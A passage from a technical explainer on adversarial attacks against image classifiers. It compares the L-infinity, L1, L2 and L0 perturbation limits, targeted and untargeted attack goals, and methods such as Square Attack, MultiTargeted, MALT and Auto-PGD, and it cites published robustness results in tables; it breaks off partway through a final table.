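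Writing the L-infinity norm directly into the objective fails because the norm depends only on the largest change. A gradient step shrinks that change and leaves a second one of nearly the same size free to grow. Carlini and Wagner saw the search swing back and forth between the two. They fixed this by penalising every change above a threshold τ and lowering τ by a tenth whenever all the changes fell below it. Their method looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification instead of using an ε fixed in advance. On CIFAR-10, the average L-infinity change was about 0.009 when they used the easiest wrong class for each image. A version of the basic iterative method that searched for the smallest workable ε did slightly better, at about 0.008.

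Chen and colleagues avoid projection by adapting a method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956. At each step the attacker finds the corner v that would be best if the loss were linear, and moves a fraction γ of the way towards it:

x′ ← x′ + γ(v − x′)

Any point on the line between two points of a box is also in the box, so the search never leaves it. The published version uses corners of the epsilon ball, and according to a footnote, images also need clipping to the valid range. Clipping the corner v first would make clipping the images unnecessary. With γ = 0.4 and the clipped corner (0, 0.70), the two-pixel image moves to (0.03, 0.64), then (0.018, 0.664), then about (0.011, 0.678). With γ = 1, a single step is the fast gradient sign method.

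Chen and colleagues consider it an advantage that their images lie further inside the ball than those of PGD, which tend to end up on its boundary. This helps an attacker who wants a small change, but under the L-infinity definition with a fixed ε, a wrong label at the boundary counts just as much as one near the centre. If the strongest errors are at the corners, stopping short of them could even be a disadvantage.

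Another approach lets the search leave the feasible set and penalises it for doing so. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, argue that PGD follows a gradient that takes no account of the clip that comes next. The gradient may keep pushing against a limit while an error lies in another direction. They measure how far each pixel value is outside its interval, square these distances and add them up to get a penalty. The search then minimises

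w × (classification loss) + (1 − w) × (penalty)

In the two-pixel example, a first value of −0.03 is 0.03 outside its interval and adds 0.0009 to the penalty. If the search goes outside the feasible set by more than a threshold, the program halves w to make staying inside more important. This threshold tightens as the search continues. At every step, the program rounds a copy of the image to 8-bit levels, clips it to the feasible set and checks its label, so every successful image can be stored in a file.

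Most of the reported experiments are targeted. With the same classification loss, the penalty method found 0.3% to 1.3% more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD and took 11% to 19% less time. Lin and colleagues' new classification loss, from the same work, gained 0.5% to 12.3% on its own. An untargeted version beat the best earlier attack by 0.3% to 2% on CIFAR-10. These gains are modest. The penalty method also had an advantage, because the researchers tuned its starting threshold separately for different networks, from 1.5ε to 8ε, while Auto-PGD ran without such tuning. Across all these comparisons, the choice of loss has mattered more than the method used to keep the image within the limits.

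### Searching without a gradient

A black-box attacker can't compute gradients, and a white-box attacker can't use them if they round to zero. Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, needs only the classifier's scores. It searches only the corners of the feasible set, where every pixel value is at one end of its interval.

A CIFAR-10 image still has about 10^925 corners, so the order in which the attacker tries them matters. The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted up or down by ε at random in each colour channel. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, are especially sensitive to this pattern. Then the attack repeats four steps:

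1. Choose a square patch at a random position.
2. For each colour channel, add either 2ε or −2ε to every value in the patch, choosing the sign at random.
3. Clip the result to the feasible set.
4. Keep the new image if its margin is lower than the old one's, and otherwise discard it.

Adding 2ε to a value and then clipping it keeps it within the limit and sets it to the top of its interval. Even a value at the bottom lands at or above the top before clipping, and a value already at the top is clipped back to where it started.

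The patches shrink on a fixed schedule. In a run of 10,000 steps, the share of the image each patch covers halves at steps 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. If the first patches each cover 5% of a 32-by-32 image, they are 7 pixels wide, and the last ones are 1 pixel wide. The run ends when the margin becomes negative. On three ImageNet networks, Square Attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier attack of its kind.

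A deep network can classify every corner correctly and still misclassify a point between them. Square Attack only tries corners, so it will never find that error. It can also get stuck at a corner where no change to a single patch lowers the margin. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a related random search approaches a point where the gradient is zero, but their proof assumes a smooth objective and no limits on pixel values. Even then, the network may still classify that point correctly.

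## How does an untargeted attack differ from a targeted one?

Untargeted and targeted attackers search the same feasible set and differ only in the label they want. Andriushchenko and colleagues write the two goals under identical limits on the altered image x′:

- untargeted: argmax_k z_k(x′) ≠ y
- targeted: argmax_k z_k(x′) = t

Here t is the wrong label that the attacker chose in advance.

In a gradient attack, the change of goal flips a sign. In their basic iterative method, Kurakin and colleagues add each step to raise the loss of the true label. In the targeted version they subtract it to lower the loss of the target:

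X′ ← Clip(X′ − α · sign(∇L(X′, t)))

The same method can therefore correctly appear with opposite signs in two papers. Goodfellow and colleagues use a plus in the fast gradient sign method, while Carlini and Wagner use a minus because they write it for a targeted attack.

### Every targeted success is also an untargeted one

Write A_t(x) for the feasible images that the classifier labels t. A misclassified image gets exactly one wrong label, so the set A(x) of all untargeted adversarial examples is

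A(x) = the union of A_t(x) over all K − 1 wrong labels t

A successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack, because the target label is wrong. But if an attacker wants a classifier to label a panda "school bus" and it outputs "gibbon", the attack succeeds only as an untargeted one. With two classes, there is only one wrong label, so the two goals are the same.

If r_t(x) is the size of the smallest change that produces label t, then the distance to the nearest error, r(x), is the smallest of the r_t(x) values over the K − 1 wrong labels. In the one-pixel classifier from earlier, the smallest change that produces class 2 is about 0.047, and the smallest that produces class 3 is about 0.130. At ε = 0.1, an untargeted attack and a targeted attack aimed at class 2 can both succeed, but no attack can produce class 3.

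A proof that an image has no untargeted adversarial example therefore rules out targeted ones for every wrong label. Proving only that no attack can get the panda labeled "school bus" doesn't rule out attacks that produce other wrong labels.

### What "strictly less powerful" means

Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones and leave them out of their experiments. "Powerful" here refers to the attacker's control over the result, since a targeted attack lets the attacker choose the label rather than only make it wrong. An ideal untargeted attack still succeeds at least as often as an ideal targeted one on the same images with the same ε.

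Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe the same relation from the attacker's side in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, where they call an untargeted attack "strictly easier" in theory than a targeted one.

The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on who picks the target, so Carlini and Wagner report three cases:

- *Best case:* attack every wrong class and keep the easiest.
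- *Average case:* pick one wrong class at random.
- *Worst case:* attack every wrong class and keep the hardest.

For the one-pixel classifier, the smallest changes are 0.047 in the best case, 0.130 in the worst and 0.089 on average. The best case solves the same problem as an untargeted attack. Carlini and Wagner leave out untargeted attacks, describing them in a footnote as a faster and often less accurate way of attacking every class and taking the closest result.

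ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and attacking every wrong one takes too long, so they sampled 100 at random for each image. The sample has only about a 10% chance of including the easiest class. Their ImageNet best case therefore tends to overstate the smallest change that causes an error, and their worst case tends to understate the largest change a target can require.

### How much harder is a chosen label?

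The target can matter more than the network. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes a targeted attack built with CLIP, a public model that matches images to text, and tested on other networks. On CIFAR-100, its success rates for five targets were as follows:

| Target | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 95.3% | 97.4% |
| Tiger | 87.0% | 95.2% |
| Motorcycle | 82.4% | 90.2% |
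| Cup | 65.3% | 97.9% |
| Road | 14.6% | 93.1% |

An attacker who needs the ResNet to label an image "road" succeeds about one time in seven. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can target "bicycle" instead and succeed on roughly 95% of images that don't show bicycles. The average over the five targets is 69%, so a study that reported only this average would understate the untargeted risk by at least 26 percentage points. The paper attributes the differences between targets to the classifier recognising some classes by features such as colour, which are hard to imitate with small perturbations. That can't be the full explanation, since the transformer was easy to push towards "road".

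*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) compares untargeted and targeted attacks on road-sign classifiers. On one of its two datasets, the untargeted attack's success rate fell less steeply and its number of queries grew more slowly than the targeted attack's. On the other dataset, the two gave similar results. These attacks don't use an L-infinity limit, so the results support the view that untargeted attacks are generally easier, but don't show how large the gap is at a given ε.

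### The argument over ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues thought the untargeted goal was good enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose few classes are very different from one another. ImageNet has many nearly identical classes, so an untargeted attack often produces what they call "uninteresting" errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They wanted errors like labelling a dog as an airplane.

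To get them, they introduced the least-likely-class method. It takes the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the clean image,

t = argmin_k p_k(x)

and uses the targeted update with the same step size and number of steps as the untargeted version. In a well-trained classifier, this class usually looks nothing like the true one. The method made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small values of ε.

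That result measures accuracy, so it counts every wrong label as an error, including labels other than the least likely class. Kurakin and colleagues used that class as the target when searching for adversarial examples, but scored the attack as untargeted.

Their complaint is reasonable if the aim is to show what an attacker can do. Changing the label from husky to malamute is a weak demonstration, because the classifier may have nearly chosen malamute for the clean photograph. The untargeted goal is better for testing a defence. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", meaning that a defence works only if no attack gets past it. A defence meant to keep the label correct has therefore failed on the husky, even if the error is minor.

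Random targets are a particularly poor test of that claim. Suppose that the allowed perturbations of each ImageNet photograph can produce exactly one wrong label. A perfect untargeted attack would succeed on every photograph, while a perfect attack on random targets would succeed on about one in 999. The random-target test would make the network look almost invulnerable, although an attacker could make it misclassify any photograph.

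In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) found a milder case of this in two real ImageNet networks, a standard one and a variant with extra layers for removing noise. Developers had trained both against random targets at ε = 16/255, the usual practice for ImageNet. The developers had found the variant more robust against random targets, and it also did better under ordinary untargeted PGD. Under a better untargeted attack, the two networks were about equally robust. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the extra layers had left fewer wrong classes within reach, which protects against random targets but doesn't help against an untargeted attack if one reachable class remains.

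The targeted goal is the right one when only certain mistakes do harm. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless. Similarly, an ImageNet user who doesn't mind confusion between dog breeds could count only errors that label a dog as something other than a dog. In both cases, the attack succeeds if it produces any label on a list of harmful ones. Someone has to write that list, but this approach answers the complaint about confusing sled-dog breeds better than targeting the least likely class does, because it still tests every error the user cares about.

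Most tests of defences don't use such a list. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025), for instance, tests its new attack only with the untargeted goal, on networks trained with five different defences at ε = 8/255. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) studies both goals, and Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to try both and state which they used.

### Why aim at one class when any error will do?

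An untargeted attack usually lowers the classifier's score for the true class, while a targeted attack raises the score for another class. Carlini and colleagues point out that these are not exact opposites, and that running a targeted attack toward each wrong class in turn sometimes finds errors that a single untargeted attack misses.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows why. Croce and Hein write it out in terms of the scores, and it rearranges to

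∇L(x, y) = sum over i ≠ y of p_i · ∇(z_i − z_y)

Each term of the loss gradient points in the direction that raises one wrong class's score relative to the true class's, weighted by the wrong class's current probability. If two wrong classes need opposite changes, the untargeted attack follows the sum of their terms. In the one-pixel classifier, brightening the pixel lowers class 2's score relative to the true class's at a rate of 1.965 and raises class 3's at a rate of 9.548. Weighting these rates by the classes' probabilities, 0.41 and 0.13, gives terms of −0.81 and +1.25. Because class 3's term is larger, a search that follows the loss from the clean image brightens the pixel and misses the error in class 2. An attack targeted at class 2 darkens the pixel and succeeds.

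Replacing the loss with the margin removes the averaging, but leaves another problem. The margin involves only the wrong class that is ahead at the current point, and that may be the wrong one to chase. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with three classes and one input. To put numbers on their example, let u be the change to the input, with ε = 0.1, and let the true class lead its rivals by

- 2 − 10u over class 1
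- 2 + 30u over class 2

Class 1 is the closer rival whenever u is positive. An untargeted search that starts at a positive u increases it to 0.1 and stops, with the true class still ahead by 1. A search that starts at a negative u moves toward class 2 and reaches −0.1, where class 2 is ahead of the true class by 1. One random start therefore succeeds half the time, and at least one of two random starts succeeds 75% of the time. Two targeted searches, one for class 1 and one for class 2, always find the error.

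Gowal and colleagues turned this into an attack called MultiTargeted. At each restart it picks the next wrong class t and runs PGD to raise z_t − z_y. The attack succeeds as soon as any wrong class has the highest score, even if that class isn't t.

For a linear classifier, K − 1 restarts, one for each wrong class t, are provably enough to find the worst feasible image. Each difference z_t − z_y is then linear in the pixels, so gradient ascent on it reaches its maximum over the box. The largest of these differences can have a separate local maximum for each class, and ordinary PGD may reach one that is not the highest.

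They also drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input. On inputs where an error existed, ordinary PGD with two random starts found it 96.16% of the time, and MultiTargeted always did. When only one wrong class was reachable, the rate for ordinary PGD fell to 92.39%. Robust networks tend to have few reachable wrong classes, so ordinary PGD is most likely to overestimate robustness on these networks.

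The proof does not hold for deep networks, because they are not linear. Gowal and colleagues construct cases in which ordinary PGD does better than their method. They expect their method to work well when a network is nearly linear across the feasible set, as adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks tend to be.

### Measured differences on the same networks

Gowal and colleagues gave ordinary PGD and MultiTargeted the same number of gradient steps, 180,000 per CIFAR-10 image. Ordinary PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 44.51%, and MultiTargeted to 44.05%. For a network trained with TRADES, a rival defence, the figures were 53.70% and 53.07%. Extra restarts hardly helped ordinary PGD, and MultiTargeted reduced accuracy more with one restart per target than ordinary PGD did with hundreds of restarts.

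On MNIST the order was reversed, and ordinary PGD was slightly stronger. With 1.8 million steps per image, it reduced accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues measured how much each network's gradients varied around test images and found that the MNIST network was much further from linear. On such a network, many starts with one loss can find more adversarial examples than a few starts for each target.

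Croce and Hein made the comparison on a larger set of networks, with two attacks. One was Auto-PGD, their version of PGD that sets its own step size. The other was FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. For the targeted Auto-PGD, they adapted their scaled margin. With π_1, π_2 and so on for the classes in descending order of score, the search raises

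−(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The targeted loss needs a different denominator from the untargeted version's z_π1 − z_π3. If the true class ranked first and the target third, the fraction would always equal 1 with that denominator, so its gradient would be zero.

The table gives the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly. The second row shows the CIFAR-10 network with the largest gap between the two versions of Auto-PGD.

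| Network and ε | Auto-PGD, untargeted | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB, untargeted | FAB, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Mądry), 8/255 | 46.03 | 44.28 | 45.41 | 44.75 |
| CIFAR-10 (largest gap), 8/255 | 48.41 | 35.93 | 38.88 | 35.41 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 31.66 | 28.48 | – | 28.74 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 32.0 | 27.7 | – | 28.4 |
| MNIST (Mądry), 0.3 | 89.75 | 90.57 | 91.75 | 93.69 |

On datasets other than MNIST, targeted Auto-PGD was stronger than its untargeted version on 29 of the 30 networks tested under L-infinity, and targeted FAB was stronger than its untargeted version on 24 of 27. On MNIST, targeted Auto-PGD was weaker on six of nine networks, and targeted FAB was weaker on eight.

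The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attacks, because they had nine targets and the untargeted ones had five random starts. Gowal and colleagues found gaps of only about half a point with equal numbers of steps, so some of the smaller differences in the table may come from the extra runs. Those runs can't easily explain the 12-point gap on one network, where Auto-PGD with the plain cross-entropy loss left 56.64% accuracy, almost 21 points more than the targeted version.

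The table has dashes because untargeted FAB needs the gradient of every class's score at every step, which takes too much time and memory with 100 or 1,000 classes. The targeted version uses only the boundary between the true class and the target, so the time and memory it needs per target don't depend on the number of classes.

An attacker can also make a single untargeted search less dependent on one loss by switching losses partway through the run, as *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) does. Combining cross-entropy with the margin lowered robust accuracy by 1.05 percentage points on average, and combining cross-entropy with Croce and Hein's scaled margin lowered it by 1.39. The margin was the most reliable single loss, but cross-entropy beat it on some networks.

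### Which classes should the attacker try?

With ten classes, an attacker can try each of the nine wrong ones as a target. Robey and colleagues' margin-based attack does this, improving a separate perturbation for each class in turn. In the version in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, every search starts from a random point within both the ε limit and the valid pixel range.

With 1,000 classes, the attacker needs a shortlist of classes to target. Croce and Hein use the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) show ImageNet photographs on which targeting those nine classes fails but targeting another class works. The class that worked had the 18th-highest score in one photograph and the 52nd-highest in another.

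A wrong class's score is a poor guide to how easily an attack can reach that class, because the gap to the true class's score can shrink faster for some classes than for others. Suppose class A scores 2 points below the true class and its gap shrinks by 10 points per unit of ε, while class B scores 3 points below and its gap shrinks by 30. If those rates hold, A needs a change of 0.2 and B only 0.1. Melamed and colleagues therefore divide each class's gap by the size of the gap's gradient. They prove that this ranking finds the nearest wrong class for a linear classifier under the L2 norm. For L-infinity, the divisor is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, as in the distance formula for two classes.

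Their attack, MALT, computes this ratio for the 100 highest-scoring classes and runs targeted Auto-PGD on the best nine. They report that on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and on some others, in a fifth of the time. MALT is faster because it runs only one of AutoAttack's four attacks. The four together take 9,727 passes through the network per image, of which the nine targeted Auto-PGD runs take 1,800. MALT makes the same number of runs and uses another 100 passes to choose the targets, for a total of 1,900. Its better choice of targets accounts for the additional successes, and it made the other three attacks unnecessary on the networks they tested. MALT still tries only nine of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes, so when all nine runs fail, the image may have an adversarial example in one of the others.

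## How does the L-infinity limit differ from other limits on the change?

The L-infinity norm measures a perturbation by its largest change to any pixel value. Researchers also use three other measures, and an altered image that is feasible under one can be far outside the limit under another. With δ_i for the change to pixel value i, the four are:

- L0: the number of values that change at all
- L1: |δ_1| + … + |δ_d|
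- L2: √(δ_1² + … + δ_d²)
- L-infinity: max |δ_i|

An L0 limit lets the attacker change a few values by any amount. An L1 limit caps the total change, however the attacker divides it. An L2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, so one large change uses more of it than several small ones with the same total. Changing one value by 0.2 uses as much of an L1 limit as changing two values by 0.1, and as much of an L2 limit as changing four values by 0.1. Under an L-infinity limit, changing every value by 0.1 uses less of the limit than changing one value by 0.2.

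For colour images, L0 can count either changed pixels or changed colour values. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel counts once whether the attacker changes only its red value or all three colour values. They take no position on which distance measure is best and leave open how well the measures match human perception.

### The argument from sensor precision

Goodfellow and colleagues based their case for L-infinity on the precision of image files. They argued that if the classes are well separated, a classifier shouldn't respond when every value changes by less than one level.

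Other norms can't exactly reproduce the L-infinity limit on each value. For example, an L2 limit that allows every value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by one level must be at least √3,072/255, or about 0.22, because the image has 3,072 values. That limit also allows a single value to change by 55 levels. An L1 limit would have to be about 12, which is enough to change twelve values from black to white.

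The argument doesn't justify an ε of one level or more, and a change of one level can be enough for an attack. Carlini and Wagner, for example, made Inception v3 misclassify ImageNet photographs by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is eight times the precision of the file, so it needs a different justification, which is that such changes don't alter what the picture shows.

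The argument also applies only to individual values. If the errors in 1,000 pixels are independent, their average brightness is about 30 times as precise as that of one pixel. A shift of less than one level across a whole region can therefore be real information, such as a faint shadow, and it may be reasonable for a classifier to respond to it. Goodfellow and colleagues' own explanation of adversarial examples also relies on many tiny changes adding up.

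### Which limit allows more?

The norms constrain one another. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, a theoretical paper from 2026, uses these standard inequalities for a perturbation δ with d values:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞
‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂

The norms are all equal when only one value changes, and they are furthest apart when every value changes by the same amount. For a CIFAR-10 image, where √d is about 55.4, an attacker who moves every value by the full ε = 8/255 produces an L2 change of 1.74 and an L1 change of 96.4. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the usual CIFAR-10 limits as 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. The L-infinity limit therefore permits changes more than three times the usual L2 limit and eight times the usual L1 limit.

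However, the L-infinity set contains neither the L1 set nor the L2 set. Changing a single value by 0.5, or about 128 levels, is just within the L2 limit and well within the L1 limit, but it is 16 times the L-infinity limit. The table shows what each limit allows, assuming that no value reaches the end of the pixel range unless stated.

| Limit | Largest change to one value | Largest equal change to all values | Values that can change by 8 levels |
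|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 8 levels | 8 levels | 3,072 |
| L2, 0.5 | 127.5 levels | 2.3 levels | 254 |
| L1, 12 | 255 levels (full range) | just under 1 level | 382 |

The L1 and L2 sets don't contain each other either. Turning one value from black to white satisfies the L1 limit, but the change has an L2 norm of 1, which exceeds the L2 limit. Changing every value by 2.3 levels satisfies the L2 limit but exceeds the L1 limit, with an L1 norm of 27.7.

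An L-infinity limit also keeps its meaning when the size of the image changes. If someone doubles an image's width and height by copying each pixel into a block of four, the same visible alteration has the same L-infinity norm, twice the L2 norm and four times the L0 and L1 norms. Limits for small images therefore can't simply be reused for large ones. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour photograph by one level gives an L1 norm of 590. That is about 30 times the main ImageNet limit of 20 used by Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*

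The inequalities can convert a certificate from one norm to another, but the converted certificate is weaker. A proof that covers every L2 change up to 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image also covers every L-infinity change up to 0.5/55.4, or 2.3 levels. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, attribute state-of-the-art L-infinity certificates to this kind of conversion. The L-infinity change covered by the same L2 proof shrinks as the image gets larger, to only a third of a level for the 224-by-224 photograph.

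### The best step under each limit

If the loss is linear, with gradient g, the attacker's best step depends on the norm. Leaving the pixel range aside, Croce and Hein give these steps:

| Limit | Best step | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | ε · sign(g) | ε × (sum of all \|g_i\|) |
| L2 | ε · g/‖g‖₂ | ε × ‖g‖₂ |
| L1 | change only the value with the largest \|g_i\|, by ε | ε × (largest \|g_i\|) |

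Under L-infinity, changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so the attacker changes them all. Under L1, each unit of change to value i raises the loss by |g_i|, so the attacker should use the whole allowance on the value with the largest gradient magnitude. Under L2, each further unit of change to the same value uses more of the allowance than the last, so the attacker should spread the change in proportion to the gradient. L0 limits only the number of values changed, so it has no best step without the pixel range, because the attacker could raise the loss indefinitely by changing one value more and more.

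The L1 step is also unrealistic if pixel values aren't kept within the valid range. With the usual limit of 12, it changes one pixel value by twelve times the difference between black and white.

The earlier linear classifier with weights 2, −3 and 1 shows how much the range matters. The clean image (0.02, 0.98, 0.50) has a score of 0.40, and the attacker needs to push it below zero. Before reaching the end of the range, the pixels can move by 0.02, 0.02 and 0.50 in the directions that lower the score. Give the attacker an allowance of 0.1 under each norm:

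| Limit of 0.1 | Fall in score, ignoring the range | Fall after clipping that step | Largest fall within the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| L2 | 0.374 | 0.127 | 0.196 |
| L1 | 0.300 | 0.060 | 0.160 |

Clipping gives the best feasible step under the L-infinity limit, but not under the other two. Under L1, an attacker who ignores the valid range would brighten the middle pixel by 0.1. Clipping reduces that to 0.02 and leaves 0.08 of the allowed change unused. The best feasible step changes all three pixels, moving the first two by 0.02 each and darkening the third by 0.06.

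With an L0 limit of one pixel, the attacker should change the third pixel, although it has the smallest weight. It is the only one with much room to change within the valid range, and turning it black lowers the score by 0.50, which is enough to cause an error.

Without the pixel range, the best L1 step changes only one value. Croce and Hein prove that, with the range, the best step changes values in order of gradient size, largest first, moving each as far as the range allows until the L1 allowance runs out. In a random image with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a value can move by 0.5 on average, so an allowance of 12 covers about 24 values (the exact average is 24.7).

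### Why projecting and then clipping fails under L1

Each PGD step ends by moving to the nearest feasible point. Under L-infinity, as shown earlier, clipping to the ball and to the pixel range, in either order, gives that point. Under L1, projecting onto the ball and then clipping to the pixel range gives a feasible point, but often not the nearest one.

If a clean image has two pixel values, (0.9, 0.5), and the L1 limit is 0.4, a gradient step might reach (1.3, 0.9), which changes each value by 0.4. The nearest point in the L1 ball is (1.1, 0.7), where each change is reduced to 0.2. Clipping then gives (1.0, 0.7), and the total change falls to 0.3 because clipping removes the 0.1 by which the first pixel exceeded white. The nearest feasible point is (1.0, 0.8), which uses the full 0.4. Clipping first and then returning to the ball doesn't reach that point either, since it gives (0.95, 0.85).

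To find the nearest feasible point, a program has to apply both limits together. It reduces every difference by the same amount λ, stopping at zero, and caps each result at the most that pixel can change within the valid range. It uses the smallest λ that brings the sum of the results within the limit. In the example, λ is 0.1, so both differences fall to 0.3, and the cap then cuts the first to 0.1. Croce and Hein show that a program can find λ by sorting, in essentially the same time as an ordinary L1 projection.

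They also prove that projecting and then clipping never lands further from the clean image, in L1 distance, than the exact method does, and under mild conditions lands strictly closer. They say this hides part of the feasible set from the attack, although an attack could still reach any feasible point by stepping exactly onto it, because neither operation moves a feasible point. L1 steps usually overshoot, however, and the two operations then pull the search inwards. In simulations with steps that changed fewer than 50 values, projecting and then clipping landed far inside the ball, while the exact method stayed at its surface. SLIDE, an earlier L1 attack that projects and then clips, changes 31 values of a CIFAR-10 image per step.

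Croce and Hein compared the methods by running several versions of PGD with each, using 100 steps on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and two robust networks. The exact method made the attacks stronger in almost every case, especially on a network trained to resist L2 changes. They then combined it with rules that adapt the step size and the number of values changed, and with an early search in balls two and three times the allowed size. The resulting L1 version of Auto-PGD clearly beat SLIDE on most networks. The figures are accuracies under attack, with 100 steps and an L1 limit of 12.

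| Network trained to resist | SLIDE | L1 Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| L1 changes | 66.6% | 61.3% |
| L2 changes | 32.3% | 27.1% |
| L-infinity changes | 14.2% | 8.0% |

These gaps of five to six points come from all the improvements together, so they don't show how much the projection contributes by itself.

Clipping can lower an attack's success rate much more when it is applied only at the end. Shirian and colleagues combined an L1 limit of 4 with a cap of 16/255 on the change to each value and attacked 4,750 CIFAR-10 images that a standard network classified correctly. The L1 attack of Pintor and colleagues succeeded on 3.8% of the images when the finished perturbation was clipped to the cap, and on about 92% when the search respected both limits at every step. For L1 Auto-PGD, the rate rose from 46.7% to about 92%. Late clipping probably affects the attack of Pintor and colleagues more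 because, like the attacks that rounding undid, it looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The experiment clipped to the cap rather than the pixel range, but in both cases clipping at the end discards part of the change, and the attacker has no chance to use the lost allowance elsewhere.

### Does robustness under one norm carry over to another?

In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) dropped the L-infinity limit to attack an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at a limit of 0.3. Their method, EAD, searches for an image that gets a wrong label while keeping a mixture of the L1 and squared L2 norms of the change small and every pixel between 0 and 1. They built the images against three undefended networks and tested them on the robust one. A setting called κ controls how far the wrong class must lead on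 the undefended networks. The table gives the untargeted results on 1,000 test images, with the sizes of the changes averaged over the successful attacks.

| Attack | Success | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.00 |
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

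These results are consistent with the network's claimed robustness, since the average L-infinity changes are far above 0.3, but they show how little that claim covers. An L-infinity limit of 0.3 allows a total change of up to 235 on an MNIST image, yet EAD fooled the network on most images with a total of about 34 by concentrating the change on fewer pixels.

Training at a larger ε doesn't solve the problem. Sharma and Chen retrained the network at different limits. At 0.3 it classified 91.1% of attacked images correctly, but at 0.4 its accuracy fell to 11.35% even on clean images. That is exactly the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so the network had probably learned to always answer "1". From ε = 0.5 upwards, no classifier can do better than this under attack. A grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within the limit for every digit, and whatever label the classifier gives it is wrong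 for all the other digits. PGD's 99.9% success at ε = 0.8 is therefore weak evidence about this network in particular.

Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results cover more networks and stay within a fixed L1 limit of 12. They used an L1 version of AutoAttack on networks with different kinds of training:

| Trained to resist | Networks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4 | 81.9–90.3% | 4.9–15.1% |
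| L2 | 3 | 89.1–91.5% | 24.0–31.0% |
| All three norms | 3 | 82.0–84.6% | 46.5–51.9% |
| L1 | 1 | 87.1% | 60.3% |

The table omits a fifth L-infinity network, which Croce and Hein describe as known not to be robust. Among the rest, training against L-infinity changes gave the least protection. One network's accuracy fell from 88.7% on clean images to 4.9%.

A linear classifier suggests why. Suppose the true class leads by 0.5. If the lead depends on one pixel value with a weight of 1, an attacker must change that value by 0.5 under either norm. If it depends on 100 values with weights of 0.1, an L-infinity attacker must change each by 0.05, while an L1 attacker needs a total change of 5. Relying on a few values makes L-infinity attacks harder but L1 attacks easier. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that training a two-class linear model against L-infinity attacks resembles adding a penalty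 on the sum of its absolute weights, which tends to push many weights to zero. Deep networks may behave differently from linear models, but the results for deep networks fit this pattern.

In recent tests by Shirian and colleagues, L1 attacks on ordinary networks mostly succeeded without large changes to single values. With an L1 limit of 20, Auto-PGD succeeded on 89.0% of the ImageNet photographs that a standard ResNet-50 classified correctly, and on 85.0% when no value could change by more than 4/255. Those capped successes are also untargeted L-infinity adversarial examples at ε = 4/255, so on this network many of the same failures meet both definitions. On two networks trained against L-infinity changes, Auto-PGD lost more than 5% of its successes even under a loose cap of 64/255. On one of them, SLIDE kept nearly all of its successes under a 4/255 cap, but without the cap it had succeeded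 on only 6% of the images, compared with 21% for Auto-PGD.

*Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for testing robustness, compares ten RobustBench networks. Their accuracy averaged 23.5 percentage points lower under the most damaging norm than under L-infinity alone, and the networks trained for L-infinity were consistently weakest under L1. A network can therefore rank near the top on L-infinity accuracy even if it fails on most images under L1.

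Developers can train against several norms at once and report union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under attacks in every norm. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, added a penalty on correlated weights to an existing method of this kind. They report these CIFAR-10 results for two sets of limits:

| Limits (L-infinity, L2, L1) | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
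|---|---|---|---|---|---|
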